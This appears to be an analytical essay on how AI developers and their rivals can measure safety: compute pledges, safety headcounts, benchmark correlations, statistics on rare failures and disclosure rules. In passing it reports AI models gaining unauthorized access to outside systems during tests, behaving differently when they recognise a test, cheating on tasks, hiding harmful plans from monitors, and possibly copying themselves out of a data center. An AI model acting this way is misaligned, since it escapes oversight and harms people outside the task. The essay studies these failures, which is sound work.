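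Even if one developer does more useful safety work than another, its system may not be safer, because a more capable system may need more of that work. A more capable system can do more damage and has more abilities for testers to check. The table shows each developer's safety work divided by the amount its system needs, with the smaller developer's need set at 1.

| Need of the larger developer's system | Smaller developer, work ÷ need | Larger developer, work ÷ need | Safer system |
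|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 50 | The larger developer's |
| 2.5 | 20 | 20 | Equally safe |
| 10 | 20 | 5 | The smaller developer's |

If the need grows in proportion to a developer's resources, as in the last row, comparing shares gives the right answer. If it doesn't grow at all, comparing budgets gives the right answer. How fast the need grows may differ from one danger to another. Teaching a model to refuse requests for weapons may get only a little harder as models improve, while catching a model that deceives its testers may get much harder.

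### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI made an unusually specific promise about how much computing power it would give to safety research. It announced a team called Superalignment, to be led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, that would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is computing power, in practice time on specialized chips.

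OpenAI's promise covered 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the company's total as it bought more chips. It was also unclear which teams would receive the computing power, because OpenAI described the new team as its main research bet on the problem but expected many other teams to contribute.

The timetable was even vaguer. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that nobody told the team how to calculate its share. According to one of his sources, the promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the promised computing power in the fourth. The table compares these readings, assuming that OpenAI started with 100 units of computing power and doubled its total each year.

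| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 1 unit for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% |

Even if a rival had learned that safety research was getting 1% of OpenAI's chips in the first year, it could not have told whether OpenAI was breaking its promise.

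About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never got close to 20%. It received a much smaller amount in the company's ordinary budget. Managers reassessed that amount every quarter and routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. The team published a study in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

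The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman and the staff revolted, while another said the team had been short of chips from the start. But they agreed that the team lacked computing power, and Leike wrote publicly after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". So there is good evidence of a shortage, though not of its exact size. Outsiders learned of it about ten months after the pledge, after the team's leaders had resigned.

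OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024 and moved the roughly 25 remaining members elsewhere in the company. In August, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as a person, had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Mission Alignment, a later team that Gizmodo describes as an apparent successor to Superalignment, lasted until February 2026.

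The changes continued that summer. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reports that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving and that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also reports the departures of the head of ethics, after less than a year at the company, and of Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams.

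A list of departures leaves out the people a company hires, and breaking up a team doesn't necessarily end its work, so this history doesn't by itself show a steady fall in OpenAI's safety. When OpenAI moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research arm, Holmes suggested in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the change could help, while granting that critics had good reason to be skeptical. Researchers who work alongside the people building a model may be able to influence it earlier. But outsiders no longer have a separate team to count. Since July 2026, a count of the people under Glaese would include researchers whose work may have little to do with safety.

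### Counting staff, money and publications

For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies approximately how many full-time technical staff on each team worked mainly on safety research, counting each person once. Five companies returned the survey, but only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". OpenAI listed eight areas of work, and Anthropic named several teams. Z.ai's figure covers people who build filters for its products and stop users from getting around safeguards. The survey distinguished that work from longer-term research, such as studying what goes on inside a model, so Z.ai's figure may not be comparable with one from Anthropic, even if Anthropic had provided it.

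*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) gives an outside estimate of safety staffing, which Olson calls rough. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of her column, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of a combined workforce of more than 11,000. Mentat points out that Olson doesn't define a safety job or disclose her method. The average also doesn't show how much the companies differ, from about 200 safety staff at OpenAI to two or three at xAI.

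These figures are secondhand. OpenAI's 200 is more than twelve times the 16 that Kokotajlo counted in 2024. Hiring may explain part of the increase, but Kokotajlo counted only people working on AGI safety, while a broader count might include people who deal with fraud or write policy. I trust the gap between xAI's three and OpenAI's 200 more than the 3.4%, because it is unlikely that reasonable differences in how safety jobs are defined could explain a gap that large.

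Spending is even harder to estimate. In its survey response, OpenAI pointed to a $25 billion commitment by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which promised in March 2026 to invest at least the first $1 billion of it within a year. The commitment covers both curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, so the total is not a safety budget. The part for AI resilience supports work such as outside testing and industry standards, and may do little to change how OpenAI builds its own models.

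Publications are easier to collect. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke gathered 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, with the latest from 2025. He gave each title to a Google model, which estimated the probability that the work was about safety, and he counted the work as safety research if that probability rounded up to 1. He then fitted a curve to safety research's share of each company's publications over time. Anthropic's share clearly fell, while OpenAI's rose and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. The uncertainty ranges for the three companies overlapped or nearly did.

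That result conflicts with Anthropic's reputation as the safety company, but readers found serious problems with the count. One pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety posts on a separate alignment site, which Finke had apparently not searched. Another noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to language models, which lowers its safety share.

The same reader's deeper objection was that companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. Suppose a company completes 10 safety studies and 90 studies on improving its models, then publishes all the safety studies but only 10 of the others. Half its publications would be about safety, although the true share is 10%. A company that completes 30 safety studies and 70 others, and publishes everything, would appear to care less about safety despite doing three times as much safety research.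 Finke accepts that publication share may have little to do with what he wants to measure, and suggests weighting papers by their number of authors. That would help distinguish a short post from a year of research, but it wouldn't account for unpublished work.

### Safety work that also sells the product

A major difficulty with these counts is deciding what qualifies as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something its user never wanted, but it also makes the model more useful to paying customers. A company with 1,000 researchers might have 30 who study how models could deceive people and 120 who train models to follow instructions. Its share of safety researchers would be 3% or 15%, depending on whether the 120 count as safety staff.

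In a race model, making AI safer is assumed to slow a company down, so it matters which work counts as safety. A company would do most of its instruction training even if it cared nothing about disasters, so counting that training overstates how much speed the company has given up for safety. Leaving it out may understate how well the company prevents accidents, because work done for profit can still prevent them.

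One way to tell the two apart is to check whether a safety score improves just because models become more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) ran this check on dozens of language models in *Safetywashing*. They combined each model's results on 12 ability tests, which included mathematics and medical questions, into one capability score, weighting the tests to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. For the study's 26 chat models, this score accounted for about 71% of the variation in those test results.

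They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with every benchmark scored so that higher meant safer. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings agree completely, 0% that they are unrelated and −100% that one is the reverse of the other. They repeated the comparison with the computing power used to train each model, where they could find or estimate it.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
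|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, for research on supervising advanced AI | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people alike in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
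| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking behavior in text games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |

Tests of ability correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, so the first five benchmarks behave much like ordinary tests of ability. A developer could raise its scores on them by training a bigger model, without any extra safety work. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such an improvement as progress on safety. They criticize Google DeepMind for reporting results on part of a bias test called BBQ as a safety measure, although that part has a 76.8% correlation with capability.

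On sycophancy, by contrast, more capable models were worse at resisting the user's opinion, so a developer that improved on this test would probably have had to work on it specifically. The scoring formula can matter as much as the subject being tested. Two common ways of scoring whether a language model's confidence matches its accuracy had correlations with accuracy of 95.5% and 20.1%.

A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful to rivals who care only about the risk of disaster, because a stronger model that makes fewer dangerous mistakes is safer in that respect, whatever the reason. But a rival can't treat a better score as evidence that the developer took more care. The developers may still have done safety work, since those with the most computing power may also have had the largest safety teams. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't show that a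 benchmark is good.

The study's chat models date from 2024 or earlier and range from very small to fairly large, and such a wide range tends to strengthen correlations. Today's leading models are closer together in ability, so correlations among them could be weaker. GPT-6.2 Astra has a low cheating rate and a high guessing rate, which fits the finding that results depend heavily on the test, but a handful of recent models is too few to estimate a correlation.

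### When AI does part of the research

Counting people also becomes less useful as AI takes over more of their work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The exact figure is uncertain because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Still, a change that large in six months matters for any measure based on staff.

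Suppose 5% of a company's researchers work on safety, and people lead 74% of its research while AI leads the rest. With that same headcount, safety makes up 3.7% of all the research if none of the AI-led work is on safety, and 8.9% if a fifth of it is.

When AI systems do the safety research, computing power becomes a more important input than staff, because the systems run on it. In 2023, OpenAI planned to build an automated safety researcher about as good as a human one, then use vast amounts of computing power to multiply its work. Rivals can learn from the news that a well-known researcher has resigned, but computing power is harder to track because a manager can move chips between projects without anyone outside the company noticing.

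### When inputs are evidence of intent

A defender of input measures could accept all of this and still argue that real spending is hard to fake. A company that gives scarce chips to safety researchers can't use those chips to train its next product. Even if the research fails, the spending may show how much the company cares about safety.

Whether rivals can infer how much a developer cares about safety from its spending depends on what the developer gets in return. Suppose a safety project sets a developer's progress back by 10 units. A careful developer values the protection at 5 units, and an indifferent one at nothing. If the project also improves a developer's reputation by 6 units, the careful developer gains 11 and goes ahead, while the indifferent one gains only 6 and doesn't. If the reputational gain is 12, both go ahead, and if it is 3, neither does, so rivals can't tell them apart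 in either case. Rivals can distinguish the two only when the reputational gain is between 5 and 10.

The argument also requires the company to give up something valuable. Announcing a project doesn't require this, so a developer indifferent to safety can gain the reputation without ever delivering the chips. It can also relabel existing product work as safety work. OpenAI's managers turned down the Superalignment team's requests while other projects were competing for the same chips, which suggests that the chips were valuable. Delivering the promised 20% would therefore have been good evidence of intent, but the announcement was weak evidence. The Future of Life Institute similarly considers public statements by leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI an unreliable guide to what the companies do.

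Inputs can also serve as a minimum standard for safety. Two or three people can't test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, monitor its agents and protect its weights, however talented they are. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which is a good reason to doubt the company's precautions even without a precise headcount. This standard is less reliable for a company that borrows tools and research from others, or whose system is too weak to do much harm. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, judged in October 2026 that the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because their abilities were limited. A company well above the minimum may also be spending its money on the wrong danger.

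Rivals can probably learn most from a change within one company, if someone counts safety staff the same way before and after. Kokotajlo used one definition for his figures, which fell from 30 to 16. His definition may be narrower than someone else's, but that would hardly explain the fall. Some staff could still have moved to other teams and continued the same work, and an outsider would have to ask each of them to find out.

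## Why developers learn late how safe their own systems are

Teams in the Armstrong model know their own safety levels for certain. A real developer can count its safety staff and chips, even if it won't publish the figures, but it can't look up how likely its system is to cause a disaster. It has to estimate that risk from the precautions it took and how the system performed in tests. Because the developer doesn't know the true risk, rivals could at best see its estimate.

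### What a clean test record can show

Suppose a system passes all n tests its developer runs. Let p be the probability that a single use fails. If the tests are independent and resemble real use, the probability of passing all n is (1 − p)ⁿ.

Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would have made the clean run less than 5% likely. The highest remaining value satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

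1. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
2. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p.
3. So np is about 3, and p is about 3/n.

If n tests produce no failures, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting operations with no deaths or complications. They give it for n above 30. At n = 30, the rule gives 10%, and the exact upper limit is 9.5%.

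| Clean tests | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures at that rate in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

A developer with 10,000 clean tests therefore can't rule out 300,000 failures in a billion uses. This is an upper limit, not a forecast, and the developer can't tell from the tests whether the true number is that high or zero.

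The rule also ignores anything the developer knew before testing. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) argues for using that knowledge, and warns that a deliberately cautious bound may backfire when used in a later decision. Suppose a developer considers only two possibilities: its system never fails in a certain way, or it fails once in 10,000 uses. In the second case, 10,000 tests would all come back clean about 37% of the time. A developer that first gave the second case a 10% chance should now give it about 4%, and expect about 4,000 failures in a billion uses. One that started at 50% should now be at about 27%, and expect about 27,000. Their estimates differ by a factor of about seven, even though their test records are identical. A rival with the full test record would still have to guess how likely the developer thought failures were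 before testing.

Testers can learn more from each test by concentrating on dangerous situations. If a failure can occur only with one kind of request, and that kind makes up a thousandth of real use, then 10,000 clean tests of it bring the 300,000 down to 300. But this works only for dangers the testers thought of, and 10,000 tests that reword the same 100 scenarios may be worth little more than 100 tests. Models may also identify a situation as a possible test. Anthropic found signs that this affected the choices of its Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*), so good behavior in tests may not carry over to ordinary use.

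### What driverless cars had that AI catastrophes lack

Driverless cars are a rare case in which a developer of an AI system eventually measured much of its safety directly. In *Driving to Safety* (RAND, 2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that they matched that rate, driverless cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

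Even that would show only that the cars were probably no deadlier than human drivers. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. The fleet would need to drive more than 11 billion miles, over about five centuries, to have a good chance of showing that its death rate was 20% lower than that of human drivers. This reasoning was not new. Ladkin (2025) complains in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the RAND study overlooked two predecessors in aerospace from almost 25 years earlier.

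Ten years later, Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. The similarity to RAND's 275 million means less than it seems to, because RAND's figure is for deaths and assumes that none occur, and Waymo's announcement gives no separate count of deaths.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 185 crashes instead of more than 1,000, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an outside study by the American road safety institute IIHS, counts 64 crashes serious enough for a person to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than for human drivers.

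Waymo could measure these outcomes because crashes are frequent. RAND calculated that 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that self-driving cars match human drivers on injuries, about a seventieth of the distance needed for deaths. Crashes are also mostly separate events. One in Phoenix seldom causes another in San Francisco, so each new mile adds evidence. The company and everyone not involved in a crash also survive it, so engineers can study what happened, correct the fault and keep measuring.

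The count also depended on reporting rules. US regulators require companies to report crashes of automated vehicles but not the miles they drive. Only Waymo volunteers its mileage, so IIHS couldn't calculate a crash rate for any other company. Even then, the researchers had to discard most of the crashes, because only 22% of the 736 on public roads with the automation engaged were serious enough to compare with the crashes people report.

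A catastrophe caused by AI has none of the features that made crashes countable. It would be rare, so a developer would normally have a count of zero until the first one. Failures might also not be independent, because millions of copies of one model share the same flaws. If a single event can trigger the same failure in every copy, a million uses without failure may provide much less evidence than a million independent trials. And nobody may be able to learn from the first catastrophe. In the Armstrong model, the winner's AI either works or ruins everyone, so the safety level describes a trial that happens only once.

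### Why the evidence comes after release

Some harm appears only when many people use a system in ways that nobody tried beforehand. A developer that releases models quickly may replace each one before seeing evidence of this harm.

Suppose people use a model 100 million times a week, and one use in 10 billion ends in a serious accident. The developer would wait about 100 weeks, on average, for the first accident. If it replaces the model after seven weeks, it has about a 7% chance of having seen one. Most likely, it will retire the model after 700 million uses without a serious accident, which is enough to rule out only accident rates above about 1 in 230 million. The true rate is 43 times lower than that, and a model ten times as dangerous would have about an even chance of the same record.

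In autumn 2026, Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks, so each was the company's newest for only a couple of weeks. People still use the older models, and the records of those models keep growing, but they aren't the ones the company uses to compete.

Developers have to judge how much of an old safety record counts toward a new model, because no formula gives the right share. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes the safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who notes that RAND's inference assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. A developer that retrains a model or gives it access to new tools breaks that assumption, but some of the old evidence still applies if most of the model's behavior stays the same.

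Common failures take far fewer trials to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model was running without the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's general releases, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary customers. But 43 runs were enough to show that the problem existed. If all of them had been clean, a failure rate of almost 7% would still have been possible.

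Understanding the failure took longer. AISI published its report on August 4, 2026, and 80 days later, on October 23, Anthropic published its analysis of what the behavior revealed about the model. By November 12, cheema was already criticizing the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2.

Longer testing before release would let developers learn some of this earlier, but testing time may be shrinking. Some testers said they were getting far less time to study models before release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Outside reviewers of developers' risk reports have to rely on the same limited evidence.

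### Leading and lagging indicators

Other industries with rare disasters measure their safety before one happens. Their safety engineers distinguish lagging indicators, which count harm that has happened, from leading indicators, which track the condition of the defenses beforehand. At an oil refinery, the number of injured workers is a lagging indicator, and the share of alarms that work is a leading one.

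On March 23, 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while restarting a unit. An instrument showed the wrong liquid level, and an alarm failed to sound. Liquid and vapor escaped through a vent stack and ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured about 180.

BP had been watching its personal-injury rate, which was improving. That rate mostly reflects frequent accidents such as falls, cuts and strained backs, and has little to do with process safety, the work of keeping dangerous materials inside pipes and tanks. In 2007, a panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken the better injury figures for a sign that its process safety was acceptable. Better evidence had been available, since vents of the same kind had released flammable vapor at least eight times in the decade before the explosion,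 without a disaster.

An AI developer could make BP's mistake by tracking what is easy to count. Millions of conversations provide plenty of data on wrong answers and rude replies, but a company may reduce both without learning whether an agent would copy itself out of a data center. An agent that cheats on a routine task is closer to a vapor release, a small failure that may precede a larger one. Published cheating rates are useful as leading indicators if the same weakness causes both small and large violations, which nobody has yet shown.

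Leading indicators measure the separate steps that lead to a disaster, which can take far fewer tests than the 3/n rule requires for the disaster itself. Suppose an agent attempts something seriously harmful in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, an automated monitor misses 1 in 100 of these attempts, and staff overlook 1 in 100 of those the monitor misses. Harm then occurs in 1 of every 10 million tasks. Showing directly that harm is this rare would take about 30 million tasks without harm, but tens of thousands of tests could give a fair estimate of all three rates.

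The calculation assumes that the defenses fail independently. But a model capable of planning serious harm may also be good at hiding it. If the monitor misses half of these attempts instead of one in 100, harm results from 1 task in 200,000, 50 times as often as calculated. The developer's figure could therefore be badly wrong even if each defense passed its own tests. In pre-release tests, AISI found that several of the properties that let monitors catch AI systems are already weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). A developer that doesn't notice this will also choose its precautions based on an overly optimistic figure.

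### A race in which nobody knows what is safe

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model a race between two firms that face this uncertainty. Each firm already has a technology that is either safe or unsafe, but neither firm knows which. The firms decide only when to release their technology, not how safe to make it.

The model has two periods. A safe system earns a firm 1 in each period if the firm has the market to itself, and half that if the two firms share the market equally. An unsafe system causes a catastrophe as soon as the firm releases it. The firm pays for part of the harm, then withdraws the system, and no further harm follows.

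A firm that doesn't release its system in the first period can use that time to test it. The test never flags a safe system as unsafe, but it may miss an unsafe one. Suppose a system has a 55% chance of being unsafe and the test detects 80% of unsafe systems. If the test finds no problem, the chance that the system is unsafe falls to about 20%.

By contrast, a firm learns for certain whether its system is safe when it releases it. Its rival learns something too, because firms that build their systems in similar ways tend to share flaws. Each firm's test results stay private, but everyone can see how a release turns out. Suppose the correlation between the safety of the two systems is 0.5, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that both are safe or both are unsafe. A firm with a clean test then estimates the chance that its own system is unsafe at about 7% if the rival's release goes well, and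 about 41% if it ends in catastrophe.

If a catastrophe costs a firm as much as one period's profit, the firm expects to profit from releasing in the second period whenever the chance of a catastrophe is below 50%. The firm that puts this chance at 41% after its rival's catastrophe would therefore still release, because it trusts its own test more. If the correlation were 0.8, its estimate would be 67% and it would not release.

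A 55% danger is far higher than a developer would accept in practice, but the same reasoning applies at lower levels. If a catastrophe cost the firm 19 times a period's profit, releasing for a single period would lose money on average once the danger exceeded 5%.

A firm that releases first gains usage data and customers who would face a cost to switch. In the model, it keeps more than half of the market if its rival enters later. The table shows one firm's expected payoff when the two systems are certain to be either both safe or both unsafe, the chance that they are unsafe is 55%, a catastrophe costs one period's profit, and an early mover keeps 80% of the market.

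| | Rival releases early | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm releases early | 0.175 | 0.26 |
| Firm waits | 0.09 | Depends on the test |

The 0.26 comes from a 45% chance of earning 1 and then another 0.8, minus a 55% chance of losing 1. A firm that waits while its rival releases avoids the catastrophe but gets only a fifth of the market if the system is safe.

Firms have more reason to wait when moving first is worth less. If the early mover keeps only 55% of the market, a firm expects a payoff of about 0.20 from waiting while its rival releases and 0.175 from releasing at the same time, so it would rather wait and learn from the rival's release. If both firms reason this way, neither may release, even when releasing would earn them more in total.

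A better test would seem to make both firms more patient. The results below show what happens when only the test improves.

| Unsafe systems the test detects | Payoff to each if both wait | Early mover keeps 80% | Early mover keeps 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.126 | Both release early | One releases, the other waits |
| 87% | 0.158 | Both release early | Both wait, though early release would earn them more together |
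| 95% | 0.198 | Both release early, though both would earn more by waiting | Both wait |

In the right-hand column, the 95% test ends early release. When the early mover keeps 80%, both firms still release early, although with this test they would do better if both waited. With the two weaker tests, they did better by both releasing early. If both waited and used the 95% test, the chance of at least one catastrophe would fall from 55% to about 5%. But a firm can still expect 0.26 by releasing while its rival tests, and even a perfect test would raise the payoff from waiting together only to 0.225, so no improvement in testing can remove the incentive to release early.

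Choi and colleagues call this outcome a race to the bottom, because both firms release early when both would gain from waiting. They find that more precise testing mostly doesn't consistently raise or lower the likelihood of such a race. But when the danger is relatively low and the first-mover advantage is large, every improvement in testing makes a race more likely. This is because better tests increase the number of situations in which the firms would do better to wait but competition keeps them from doing so, not because the firms become more reckless.

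Firms also have more reason to release early when their systems are similar. If both systems are likely to be safe, the firms expect to share the market later, and the first to release gets the larger part. With a perfect test and an 80% share for the early mover, both firms release early if their systems are identical. If the systems' flaws are unrelated, the same numbers allow two equilibria, one where both firms wait and one where both release early. A firm expects 0.349 from waiting and 0.310 from releasing if its rival waits, but 0.288 from waiting and 0.299 from releasing if its rival releases. The firm therefore mainly needs to know what its rival will do, and learning how safe the rival's system is would not settle the choice.

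The model leaves out investment in safety, as the paper acknowledges, so it can't show whether competition makes firms less careful while they are building a system. It also makes the evidence from release far clearer than it would be for a rare danger. In the model, an unsafe system always causes a catastrophe in its first period, so one period without a catastrophe proves that a system is safe. If an unsafe system instead had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe in each period, one period without a catastrophe would lower the probability that the system is unsafe only from 55% to about 49%. A rival that had waited to learn from the release would have given up its chance to be first and learned very little.

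## What rivals can learn about each other's safety

Rivals in the model by Choi and colleagues learn only from how a release turns out. Real rivals can also read what a developer publishes, test its products and hire its former employees. The table lists the main channels and what each can show, including about models that a company uses only internally.

| Channel | What a rival learns | Usual delay | Who controls it | Models used only inside the company |
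|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The rules a company says it follows | None, until the rules change | The company | Rules for internal use, if any |
| Model or risk report | Test results and admitted failures | From release day to a month or more | The company | Whatever the company decides to tell |
| Outside review | A second opinion on private evidence | Two to three months | The reviewer, within limits the company sets | Sometimes the main subject, with evidence removed |
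| Legal disclosure | The public part of what regulators receive | Days for regulators, up to a year or more for rivals | Lawmakers and the company | Summaries that officials keep confidential |
| Incident | A failure that somebody noticed | Days to many months | Whoever discovers it | Little, unless outsiders are affected |
| Test of a released product | How the model treats a customer | Hours or days | The tester | Nothing |
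| Departing staff | Internal disputes and neglected promises | Months | The person leaving, within the limits of a contract | Possibly a lot, up to the last day at work |

### What companies publish about themselves

A safety framework sets out which dangers a company will test for and what precautions it will take at each level of danger. Rivals can read a published framework but can't see whether the company follows it. Sometimes the rules are too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has broken them. The Future of Life Institute found that some frameworks lack measurable thresholds, and that xAI has no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release. It also urged Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral to publish a full framework, so rivals had no full framework to read for four of the nine companies in its index.

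Risk reports can be much more informative. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, describes the company's models and precautions as of July 15. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* highlights Anthropic's admission that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that should stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists several other admissions, including a case in which unrestricted, unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources.

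A rival testing the public product would presumably have found the filters working throughout those eleven months. Rivals learned of the failure about 15 months after it began, and only because Anthropic reported it. Such candor makes companies harder to compare, because a company that searches for its own failures and publishes them looks worse than one that has the same failures and stays silent.

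### Models that never leave the company

In the August report, Anthropic also disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it rated slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5 and had no plans to release. So in mid-July, no outsider could test the company's most capable model.

This is a problem for a race model in which only the strongest system counts. An internal model may also be dangerous in ways that a product isn't. If staff use it to write training code or monitor other models, a flaw in it could spread to its successors before any customer sees them. The Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to assess such risks before wide internal use.

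METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the one time outsiders have looked inside several competitors at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, an evaluation group, assess the agents they were using internally. METR reports that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The assessment covered February 16 to March 16, and companies have since replaced many of the models they were using then.

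### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, directly covers internal models. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

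Rivals see only part of this. The law exempts the incident reports and the internal-use summaries from public records requests, and lets companies black out trade secrets and security details in what they publish. From 2027, the office must publish an annual report on incidents, with the information anonymized and combined. A company could learn from it that a developer had a serious incident, but not which one.

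New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. In the EU, companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each of their most powerful models, but publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risk. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties the code covers.

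Under all three sets of rules, regulators learn more than rivals do. The American rules may also change. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a draft federal bill from Anthropic that would override much state law.

### Incidents, product tests and people who leave

A developer can't keep an incident secret if somebody else discovers it. Rivals know that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its cybersecurity exercise because the UK AI Security Institute ran the exercise and published the result.

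Even a developer may not know about evidence in its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. The testers had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a setup error gave it access. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on July 30. The search missed the fourth, from January 2026. Staff came across it in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and Anthropic published it on September 9.

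Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. A developer that had not searched would have had nothing to report.

Rivals also have to interpret each incident. The four cases could reflect badly on the model, on Anthropic or on the partner that built the tests. In a letter to Congress that it later walked back, Anthropic called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than evidence of misaligned goals.

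Tests of released products are much quicker. A rival can start within hours of a release, and the developer has little control over the tests. But the rival tests the model together with its safeguards, so a refusal may come from a filter that doesn't apply to the company's own staff. The models in Anthropic's four cases, for instance, ran without the usual cyber safeguards.

Former employees can describe what neither products nor reports show. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, said publicly that his team there had been short of computing power, and joined Anthropic the same month. Confidentiality agreements limit what former employees can tell a new employer, and their knowledge soon becomes outdated. They may also have left over a dispute, which gives them a reason to speak but perhaps a one-sided view.

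### How much a quiet year reveals

Rivals most often observe that nothing has gone visibly wrong. Suppose a rival thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that a careful developer has a 95% chance of getting through a year without a visible incident, compared with 85% for a careless one.

After a quiet year, the probability that the developer is careful is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.85), or about 53%. After a year with an incident, it is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.15), or 25%. Quiet years are weak evidence because careless developers usually have them too. About ten in a row would raise the estimate to 75%, and a single incident would then return it to about 50%.

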